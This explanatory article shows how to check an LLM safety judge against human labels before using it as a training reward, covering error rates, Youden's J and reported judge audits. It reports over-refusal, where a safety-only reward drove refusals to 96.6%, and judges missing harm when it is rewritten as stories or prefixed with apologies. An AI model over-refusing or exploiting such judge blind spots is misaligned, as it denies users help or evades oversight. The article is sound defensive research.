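# Checking a Judge Model Against Human Labels on Safety-Critical Cases Before Using It as a Reward

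## How a judge model becomes a reward, and how it is checked against people

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Later stages shape its behavior, such as how it follows instructions, what tone it takes, and which requests it declines. In one of these later stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and each answer receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

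A program can often compute the reward for an arithmetic problem or a piece of code by checking the answer, but no such program can check whether a reply about medicines would help someone hurt themselves. The older solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the steps as defining the desired behaviour, collecting human feedback, and using that feedback to train a "reward model" that supplies the score.

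Human feedback is slow to collect, becomes outdated when the rules change, and can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators who ranked replies to people talking about self-harm favoured the ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

Developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to score the responses of the model being trained. The judge reads a request and a response and gives a verdict, here "pass" or "flag", based on content rules, a written standard for which responses are harmful. (Many papers call this standard the "policy", but in reinforcement learning "policy" also means the model in training.) A judge reward uses these verdicts as the score that changes the trained model's behaviour. The trained model learns whatever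 the judge rewards, even when the verdict is wrong, which is why the judge should be compared with human labels first.

### One step of training

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small open chat models with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. At each step, the model being trained wrote 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, and Jev scored all 256. When the prompt was a harmful request, the reward was one minus the probability of harm. On the other prompts, Jev scored whether the response refused, and refusing lowered the reward. Each run lasted 300 steps and produced 76,800 responses. Human annotators later labelled only 200 responses, drawn from two of the runs.

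The algorithm compares each response only with the others written for the same prompt. Suppose a pass-or-flag judge passes six of eight responses and flags two, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. The average reward is 0.75, so training makes the six passed responses more likely, because they score 0.25 above average, and the two flagged responses less likely, because they score 0.75 below. If one of the six is actually harmful, training reinforces it as strongly as the other five.

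When all eight scores are equal, there is nothing to compare, so the model being trained learns nothing from that prompt. Lee and colleagues found no signal in 92% of the groups of responses to harmful requests with a pass-or-flag reward on one of the two chat models. With the probability itself as the reward, the share was 70–75%.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built an early and well-documented judge reward. They had noticed that language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow, so "Does this text contain an apology?" is easier than "How well does this response follow our rules?" They therefore split their rules for content and for how to refuse into 21 true-or-false statements about a response, called propositions. Examples are that the response contains disallowed content, that it refuses, that it apologises, and that it criticises the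 user's morals.

A grader model reads the request, the response and instructions with a few worked examples, and answers yes or no. The probability it puts on "yes" becomes a number, φ. The total reward adds these numbers, each with its own weight w, to the score of an ordinary reward model that knows only about helpfulness:

R(total) = R(helpful) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each prompt, of known quality. For a request that the model ought to refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one that supplies the forbidden material. The fitting procedure then penalises the weights whenever a better response fails to beat a worse one by at least a full point. What counts as ideal depends on the request. Malware calls for a short apology and a refusal, a person in despair for a gentler one, and a question about the best way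 to steal a base in baseball for an answer. (The comparison model, which had learned from human safety labels, refused the baseball question.)

The reward worked reasonably well. In a human evaluation, the model trained with it gave responses free of disallowed content 97.3% of the time, compared with 93.6% for a model trained on helpfulness alone, and refused far fewer acceptable requests than the model trained on human safety data.

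The researchers checked the grader itself less thoroughly. They labelled 518 responses by hand, marking each proposition true or false, and reported mean accuracies of 43.8%, 68%, 74.8% and 93.6% for graders of four sizes. They used the largest, which was comparable to GPT-4. But they had tuned the grader's instructions by hand against the same labelled set, so the figures probably overstate its accuracy. The mean also covers all 21 propositions equally, so a mistake about an apology counts as much as a mistake about bomb instructions.

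The breakdown by proposition is more informative. On disallowed content, the largest grader was right 96.9% of the time, the second smallest 92.5%, and the smallest 7.4%. The last two figures add up to about 100%, as do the same two graders' figures for threatening language (97.6% and 2.9%). The smallest grader probably answered yes to nearly everything and the second smallest no to nearly everything, on a set where about one response in fourteen contained disallowed content. If so, the second smallest grader detects almost no disallowed content despite its 92.5% accuracy. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this, because it combines false positives and false negatives.

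### Harmful requests and harmful responses

Before counting a judge's errors, we have to specify whether it is judging the request or the response, because often only one of them is harmful. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model declines, the request is harmful and the response is acceptable. A judge of responses makes an error if it flags that refusal because the conversation is about bombs.

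OpenAI based GPT-5's safety reward on whether a response would materially help someone do harm. Training had taught an earlier model, o3, to react to the apparent intent of the request instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3 refused a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance when the wording sounded sinister, but answered a bland wording of the same question in full.

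The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the content rules. A detailed answer with h = 0.9 that seriously breaks the rules has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A refusal that points to safe alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The formula depends heavily on s being right. If the judge wrongly gives the detailed answer s = 1, its reward is 0.9, which is higher than the refusal's.

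Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes a reward that combines a model of human preferences with a "Critic", a prompted model that grades responses against set rubrics. In *SDGO* (2025), the model being trained is its own judge and labels the request and the response separately. It earns +1 for refusing a request that it labels harmful and −1 for giving a harmful response to such a request.

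A model rewarded only for harmless responses can earn the reward by refusing everything. The Qwen Team (2025) tested such a reward in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. They gave a small model a reward of 1 when their judge classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without written reasoning, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests. With a second version of the reward, which added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, the rate was 5.3%.

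WildGuard, an open safety classifier, rated 98.1% of the second model's responses safe. A large general-purpose Qwen model, acting as judge, rated 86.5% of them safe. Only human labels can show which judge is closer to the truth.

### Checking the judge

The usual way to check a judge is to have people label a set of responses, run the judge on the same set, and report how often the two agree. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, note that benchmarks of judges typically report this as accuracy or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Some researchers instead rely on agreement rates from earlier work. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) justifies GPT-4o as its safety judge by citing earlier work that found over 80% agreement with people. Because that rate was measured on different responses, it is little evidence of how well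 GPT-4o judges the responses in the new study.

A better check starts from a table with four cells. Take 100 responses. Each has a reference label, meaning the human verdict, from one rater or a panel, against which the judge has to stand. (People get things wrong too; for now, take the label as the truth.) Suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: acceptable | Total |
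|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Overall agreement is the share of responses on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label, here 15 + 72 out of 100, or 87%. The base rate is the share of responses whose reference label is "harmful", here 20%.

The miss rate is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge passes, which is 5 out of 20 in the harmful column, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly acceptable responses that the judge flags, which is 8 out of 80 in the acceptable column, or 10%. Papers often report one minus the miss rate, called "recall" or "sensitivity", and one minus the false-alarm rate, called "specificity".

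Youden's J, an index that dates from 1950 and comes from medical testing, puts the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

In the example, J = 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that tosses a coin misses half of the harmful responses and flags half of the acceptable ones, so its J is 0. A judge that passes everything or flags everything also gets 0, because one of its two error rates is 100% and the other is 0%. A judge with a J below 0 is worse than guessing, and reversing its verdicts would improve it.

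Here, "harmful" is the positive class, as in medicine, where a positive test means that the disease is present. A miss is therefore a false negative, and a false alarm is a false positive. Alloula and colleagues follow the same convention, so their "false negative" rates are miss rates. In work on judges that mark mathematical answers, however, "positive" usually means that the judge accepted the answer, so a false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepted, which is a miss in the terms used here. The Qwen Team call safe prompts positive and unsafe ones negative when they describe their training data, but some of their result tables score the detection of harmful text. "False positive rates" from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat the same class as positive.

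Filling in the four cells requires the judge's verdict and the human label on the same response, which many human evaluations don't provide. Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers, three to five for each comparison, rate responses to 2,000 prompts, and report that the human results were consistent with those of their automatic graders. People rated 90% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning version safe, against 85% for o3, and the graders also ranked GPT-5 higher. This is decent evidence about which model is safer but weak evidence about the graders, because the reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's content rules, and because totals can match even when individual verdicts differ. In the table above, people call 20 of the 100 responses harmful and the judge flags 23, yet they disagree on 13.

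Lee and colleagues compared verdicts with labels before they trained anything. They ran Jev on WildGuardTest, a public set of responses with human labels, and examined the verdicts it gave with at least 93% confidence, because their design allowed a stronger judge to handle the rest. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It did not confidently flag any of the acceptable responses, so all its confident errors were harmful responses it had passed.

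## How high overall agreement hides errors on harmful cases

Suppose people label 10,000 responses and find 100 of them harmful, a base rate of 1%. The judge flags 60 of the harmful responses and passes the other 40. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 acceptable ones.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 60 | 99 | 159 |
| Judge passes | 40 | 9,801 | 9,841 |
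| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the human labels on 60 + 9,801 = 9,861 responses, or 98.6%, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. But it misses 40% of the harmful responses, and would give them the full reward if it were used as a reward model.

A program that passes every response would be wrong about the 100 harmful ones and right about the other 9,900, so it would agree with people 99% of the time. A developer who chose by overall agreement would pick this program over the judge, even though it detects no harmful responses.

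To see why, write p for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

overall agreement = 1 − p × m − (1 − p) × f

With p = 0.01, a judge that misses every harmful response loses only one percentage point of agreement. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0 to 1% lowers agreement by almost as much. A judge therefore has higher agreement than the pass-everything program only if the harmful responses it catches outnumber its false alarms. The judge in the example catches 60 and raises 99 false alarms, so it has lower agreement, although it's clearly more useful.

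### What overall agreement guarantees about a slice

The same reasoning applies to any slice, meaning a subset of cases defined in advance, such as one category of harm or one language. Let w be the slice's share of all the labelled responses, a the agreement inside the slice and b the agreement outside it. Overall agreement A is their weighted average:

A = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Agreement outside the slice can't exceed 100%. Setting b to 1 and solving for a gives the lowest agreement that the slice can have:

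a ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / w

Here 1 − A is the share of all responses that the judge gets wrong. In the worst case, all those errors fall inside the slice. If there are enough errors to fill the slice, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and overall agreement doesn't guarantee any agreement within the slice.

| Slice's share of the responses | Guaranteed when A = 95% | When A = 98% | When A = 99% | When A = 99.9% |
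|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A judge would need 99.9% agreement overall to guarantee 90% agreement on a slice that makes up 1% of the responses. This is a worst-case bound. In every cell of the table, all the judge's errors could instead fall outside the slice.

If the slice consists of all the harmful responses, agreement on it is one minus the miss rate. If the slice is a topic, high agreement can still hide missed harmful responses. For example, suppose a slice has 500 responses to people who mention self-harm, and humans labeled 10 of them harmful. A judge that passes all 500 agrees with the human labels on 98% of the slice but catches none of the harmful responses.

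### How rare the cases can be

Some of the cases that developers worry about most have base rates well below 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The shares of users active in a given week are larger, at 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% for conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

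A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about one message of the first kind and five of the second. These figures count messages from people who may be in distress, and harmful replies to them are rarer still unless the model answers every one badly. A judge could be wrong about every reply to a suicidal user and still agree with people on 99.95% of ordinary traffic.

OpenAI compares detecting such conversations to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among 10,000 people, a test that catches every case and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would give one correct alarm and about 100 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 99%. Labeling everyone healthy would be 99.99% accurate, even though it misses the one person who is sick.

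For this reason OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations as well as ordinary traffic. Each test set contains more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they are likely to draw out bad replies, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets don't represent ordinary use. Similarly, harmful responses make up between a fifth and a half of the labelled sets in several of the judge audits below. Misses therefore affect overall agreement much more than they would in ordinary traffic, but the overall figures still hide many errors on harmful cases.

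### Errors that gather in one category

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to sensitive prompts. For each pair, the judge chose the safer response or called a tie. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and compared its choices with those of trained annotators. Because the judge compared two responses instead of passing or flagging one, its disagreements with the annotators aren't misses in the sense used so far. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%.

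The 11 judges' overall agreement with the annotators ranged from 62% to 71%. On self-harm, agreement ranged from 47% to 59%, and every judge's agreement was 9 to 15 percentage points lower than its overall figure. On child sexual abuse material, agreement ranged from 66% to 78%.

The overall figures mostly reflect the easier category, child sexual abuse material, which accounted for half of the pairs (1,152) because the researchers sampled it heavily for its importance. Only 108 pairs, under 5%, concerned self-harm. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 agreed with people on 71% of all pairs and 59% of the self-harm pairs, the highest single-model scores on both. If it had disagreed with people on every self-harm pair, its overall agreement would have fallen only to about 68%, the same as GPT-4o's.

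With 108 self-harm pairs, each judge's agreement rate on self-harm is uncertain by about nine points either way, so small differences between judges mean little. The gap between self-harm and the rest is more convincing because it appears for all 11 judges, though they were all tested on the same 108 pairs. When the larger models voted as a panel, agreement on self-harm rose only to 60%.

A developer also can't assume that different judges are weak in the same categories. Sexually explicit material was Mistral Large's best category, at 73%, and Command R's worst, at 47%.

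Some errors stay hidden because the labelled set doesn't contain the cases that would expose them. Refusals usually begin with an apology, so a judge can score well by treating apologies as a sign of safety. To test for this, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each response with a copy that had an apology added to the front, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo, whose agreement with people was an unremarkable 67%, favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. Command R Plus, whose 62% agreement was the joint lowest, recognised nearly all the ties.

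A judge's consistency with itself also varies by harm category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on the same responses in English and in five translations. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency, not correctness. On requests about automated decisions and regulated fields such as finance, the judge Command A gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was close to zero because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. On violence and other overt harms, most judges had lower raw agreement but higher chance-corrected agreement.

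### Errors that appear when the style changes

The wording of a response can change a judge's miss rate even when its content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 responses that humans had labelled harmful and 50 they had labelled acceptable as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' original verdicts. Their labels matched the original human labels on 99% to 100% of the responses, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

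The story style had the largest effect. The table gives each judge's figures on the original responses and then on the stories.

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 83% → 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 70% → 63% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 93% → 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 92% → 90% |

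WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 each lost two points of overall agreement. WildGuard passed five more harmful responses than before and raised three fewer false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 passed one fewer harmful response and raised three more false alarms. WildGuard's change is much worse for a developer who needs to keep harmful text out of a model's training, but overall agreement doesn't show the difference.

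With only 50 responses, each one changes the result by two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's increase from 6 misses to 18 is harder to attribute to chance than WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6.

Half of the responses in this test were harmful. If only 1% had been, with the same miss and false-alarm rates as in the test, the HarmBench classifier's overall agreement would have risen from 78% to 86% when the responses were turned into stories, even though its miss rate tripled. A team that monitored only overall agreement would think the judge had improved.

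The share of harmful responses can also change which judge agrees more often with human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority label of human raters on 596 responses, about 45% of them harmful, judging by the published rates. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this task, caught 97% of the harmful responses and matched the human label 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, caught 6% and matched the human label 57% of the time. But the classifier also flagged about 16% of the acceptable responses, while the Qwen model flagged under 1%. If those rates held on a set where only 1% of responses were harmful, agreement would be about 84% for the classifier and about 98% for the Qwen model.

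### The same judge on responses from other models

Developers often choose a judge because it did well on someone else's labelled set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well such results carry over. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests, some in plain form and some adversarially altered. People rated the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared four safety judges' verdicts with these labels.

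Two of the paper's figures need correcting. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses and outside labellers labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642, as the abstract states. The introduction's figure of 6,442 is wrong. The paper also swaps two percentages, giving the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The harmful responses are actually 22% of the total, which fits the paper's remark that the counts fall as the harm ratings rise.

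The corrected figure is interesting in itself. People labelled only responses that yet another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so nearly four out of five of that judge's flags were false alarms. (It also means that the set contains few easy refusals, on which any judge would score well.)

For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful for every combination of source model and prompt type. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. On the same unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

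A different threshold for flagging wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's responses, another judge, JailJudge, scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the type of prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy also varied between categories of harm and between individual requests. On the 41 requests that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was 70%. On several other requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so adding a second or third judge would have given false reassurance.

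Across the sets discussed so far, the HarmBench classifier's overall agreement with human labels was 90%, 83%, and 45% to 58%. These sets differ in more than the source of the responses. Part of the low result may come from the labelling rule in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which counts a response as harmful if the model tries to comply, even when the instructions would never work. A judge that defines harm differently will disagree with such labels even if it works as intended. But a developer who had seen only the 90% figure would have had no warning that agreement could be much lower on other sets, or that the labelling rule might affect it.

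### A pilot in which a constant answer beat the judge

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small test on subtler cases, where a model has to work out which words count as instructions. For example, it might have to decide whether to obey a command quoted in a document. Reynolds wrote 18 such items, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous content, such as colour words and dummy secrets. Three small open models answered each item, and Reynolds labelled the 54 responses. One of the three models then judged them all.

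The judge agreed with Reynolds on safety risk for 72.2% of the responses. Answering "no risk" every time would have matched his labels on 79.6%, because he gave a risk label to only 11 responses. The judge's label matched his on none of those 11.

That last result is slightly less bad than it sounds, because only exact matches counted. The agreement corrected for chance was a little above zero, which couldn't have happened if the judge had marked all 11 as free of risk. The judge probably marked a few of them as risky but gave them a different label from the human one.

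The pilot is weak evidence about judges in general. One person wrote the items, the expected answers and the labels, and the 54 responses amount to fewer than 54 independent cases because they answer only 18 items. The judge also graded its own answers and could see what the right behaviour was, which should have made its task easier.

Reynolds repeated the exercise with two other judges, and there the gap between agreement and detection is plain. Seven of the 54 responses broke the rules that the items laid down. With the expected behaviour visible, the results were:

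| Judge | Agreement on rule-breaking | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash (the original judge) | 88.9% | 3 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 5 of 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.6% | 6 of 7 |

Mistral 7B had by far the lowest agreement, well below the 85.2% that always giving the same answer would score, yet it caught more violations than GLM-4.7-Flash. Mistral Small had the highest agreement and caught the most violations, though it caught only 3 of the 7 once Reynolds removed the expected behaviour from its instructions. Mistral Small also had the highest agreement on a separate question, whether the response had completed its task, but it never used the label "partial", which applied to 11 of the 54 responses.

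### Judges that miss little, and what to divide by

A judge with unimpressive overall agreement may still catch nearly all harmful responses. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a judge to evaluate a safety method for models that take spoken input. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdicts.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: acceptable | Total |
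|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| Judge passes | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| Total | 186 | 314 | 500 |

Overall agreement was 90.8%, far below the 98.6% in the example of 10,000 responses, but the judge passed only 3 of 186 harmful responses, a miss rate of 1.6%. Its weakness was false alarms, which it raised on 43 of 314 harmless responses (13.7%). All 43 responses began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. This is a systematic error, one that a judge makes repeatedly on the same kind of case.

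Lin and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.6%, which is 3 misses divided by all 500 responses. Calculated the same way, the judge in the example of 10,000 responses has a lower rate of 0.4% (40 out of 10,000), even though it passes 40% of the harmful responses and the judge in Lin and colleagues' paper passes only 1.6%. Dividing the misses by the number of harmful responses ranks the two judges correctly.

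The choice of denominator matters in other reports too. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge responses in 12 South Asian languages. It reported 8.25% false negatives in an error analysis of 400 samples and noted that the judge missed harmful outputs in languages with less training data. Since 8.25% of 400 is exactly 33, the figure is probably a share of all the samples. The miss rate on harmful cases would then be 11% if 300 of the samples were harmful, or 33% if 100 were.

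In other recent checks, judges also caught most of the harmful cases despite modest agreement with human labels. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of counselling responses agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of cases, depending on whose labels the researchers used, and caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the responses that the experts called harmful. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge of hate speech matched 86.4% of an older set of human labels and caught about 92% of the hateful texts, and about the same share in a new sample from nine models.

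Low agreement can even result from a deliberate choice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a panel of judges that its developers tuned to reduce misses on adversarial material. The panel passes 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. This was the best balance among the candidates, but it still fell short of the benchmark's own target. If 1% of responses were hazardous, a judge with these error rates would agree with people only about 62% of the time, 37 points below the program that passes everything.

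Errors can also run in the opposite direction from those in *SARSteer*. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well AI systems resist misuse, the automatic evaluator disagreed with the first human labels on 84 responses. It had passed 74 that people called harmful and flagged 10 that people called acceptable. When reviewers labelled the 84 again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms. The leaderboard reports the rates of both kinds of error for each domain, with the number of harmful and harmless responses used to calculate them.

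## What reinforcement learning does with a judge's errors

Suppose a judge reward pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. An acceptable response earns the 1 unless the judge raises a false alarm, so its average reward is one minus the false-alarm rate. A harmful response earns the 1 only when the judge misses it, so its average reward is the miss rate. The difference between these averages is what moves the trained model towards acceptable responses, and it equals Youden's J:

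(1 − false-alarm rate) − miss rate = J

The same calculation applies to any slice, using the judge's error rates on that slice. Suppose the judge misses 70% of the harmful responses in one slice and flags 40% of the acceptable ones. The slice contains 2% of all harmful and 2% of all acceptable responses, and both error rates are 5% elsewhere.

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Acceptable response earns | Harmful response earns | J |
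|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 70% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Everything else | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| All responses | 6.3% | 5.7% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

In the slice, harmful responses get a higher reward on average than acceptable ones, so training makes harmful responses more likely there. The overall figures don't reveal this. The judge agrees with the reference labels on about 94% of all responses, and its J of 0.88 looks excellent.

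Training compares responses only within a prompt, so reliable verdicts on other prompts don't cancel the bad ones. If the slice is a topic, every comparison on that topic is subject to the bad error rates. Good behaviour learned on other topics may carry over to this one, but the reward on the slice discourages it.

A slice can also be a style of writing, and then training compares responses from inside and outside the slice on the same prompt. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled on stories, so as a reward it would give harmful stories three times as much reward on average as plain harmful text. Acceptable responses would still get the most reward, but stories would probably make up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses. The judge's miss rate on the trained model's output would then rise during training, even though the judge hadn't changed.

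### The sign of J decides the direction

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of this reward gap over a whole training run with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, as described earlier, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the response's advantage, sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages that response.

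Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad response to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. In the simplest version of their analysis, p changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. When J is positive, bad responses die out. When J is 0, the model drifts without learning anything. When J is negative, bad responses take over.

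The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of those verdicts at random. In the table, a miss is a wrong program that earned the reward, and a false alarm is a correct program that didn't. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | Misses | False alarms | Problems solved after training |
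|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The J in the last row is the same as in the example slice, and training with it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Every prompt in that run had a negative J, so the damage should be narrower if only 2% of prompts do. The collapse may also have reinforced itself, because the training software gave a reward of 0 to answers over the length limit, whether or not they were correct.

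Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not its final performance. Training with a judge whose J is 0.5 should take about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. Their experiment can't settle whether the noisier runs eventually catch up, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when those runs were still behind.

They also conclude that misses are more damaging than false alarms, since misses gave the worse result at a J of 0.3. I think their formula supports a narrower conclusion, that learning is faster when σ is small, which happens when nearly all responses get the same verdict. Most programs in this experiment were wrong, so a checker that never passed a wrong program gave almost all zeros, which kept σ small. For a model that already gives mostly acceptable responses, the formula predicts that false alarms slow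 learning more than misses do. This concerns only the speed of learning, and a miss still rewards a harmful response.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its original version. In the same analysis, when J is negative, the penalty keeps the model from reaching the point where it gives only bad responses, but the model still ends up worse than it started.

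### Errors scattered at random

Training can tolerate many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. They reversed the test results for the whole group of responses to a problem with a set probability. At a probability of 20%, four groups in five push the model the right way and one pushes it equally hard the wrong way. On average, this leaves 60% of the original signal, which is again J, since both error rates are 20%.

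With correct verdicts, the trained model's average score on the unit tests was 0.890. The average stayed within one percentage point of this when the verdicts were reversed in 5% to 20% of the groups, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The differences at 30% and below are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and the test set had only 90 problems.

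The researchers also generated new noise each time a problem came up, so if a correct program lost its reward once, a similar program would probably earn it the next time. Systematic errors don't average out this way, and Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

They tried two language models as judges, asking each to predict whether a program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained on correct verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing programs, but the smaller one was less often right when it predicted a pass. There was only one run per judge, so the results suggest a risk but don't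 reliably measure its size.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports larger losses, even without a judge. It re-examined claims that models could learn from training data with entirely wrong answers, and found that some of those answers were correct. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a task about writing database queries, real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Training algorithms modified to handle noise did no better than basic GRPO. An annotation error is the same each time its question is used in training, so it resembles a judge's systematic error more closely than freshly drawn noise does.

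### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, it can in principle correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the same relationship as above. With a true reward of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the average reward from an imperfect judge is

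J × true reward + miss rate

Their first correction reverses this by subtracting the miss rate from each reward and dividing by J. With 10% misses and 20% false alarms, J is 0.7, so a pass gets a reward of (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29 and a flag gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for good responses and exactly 0 for bad ones. Dividing by J also makes individual rewards noisier, especially when J is small.

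The second correction needs only the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 20%, a pass counts as +0.2 and a flag as −0.8. Good responses then average 0 and bad ones −0.7, so training still moves the model in the right direction on average.

Both corrections assume that the judge's error rates depend only on whether the response is good, and that J is positive. A judge with a bad slice breaks the first assumption. Correcting the example judge with its overall error rates would change the average rewards in the slice to 0.61 for acceptable responses and 0.72 for harmful ones, so the harmful responses would still earn more.

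GRPO can also undo a correction without anyone noticing. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, makes almost no difference. Cai and colleagues therefore had to apply their corrections without this standardisation.

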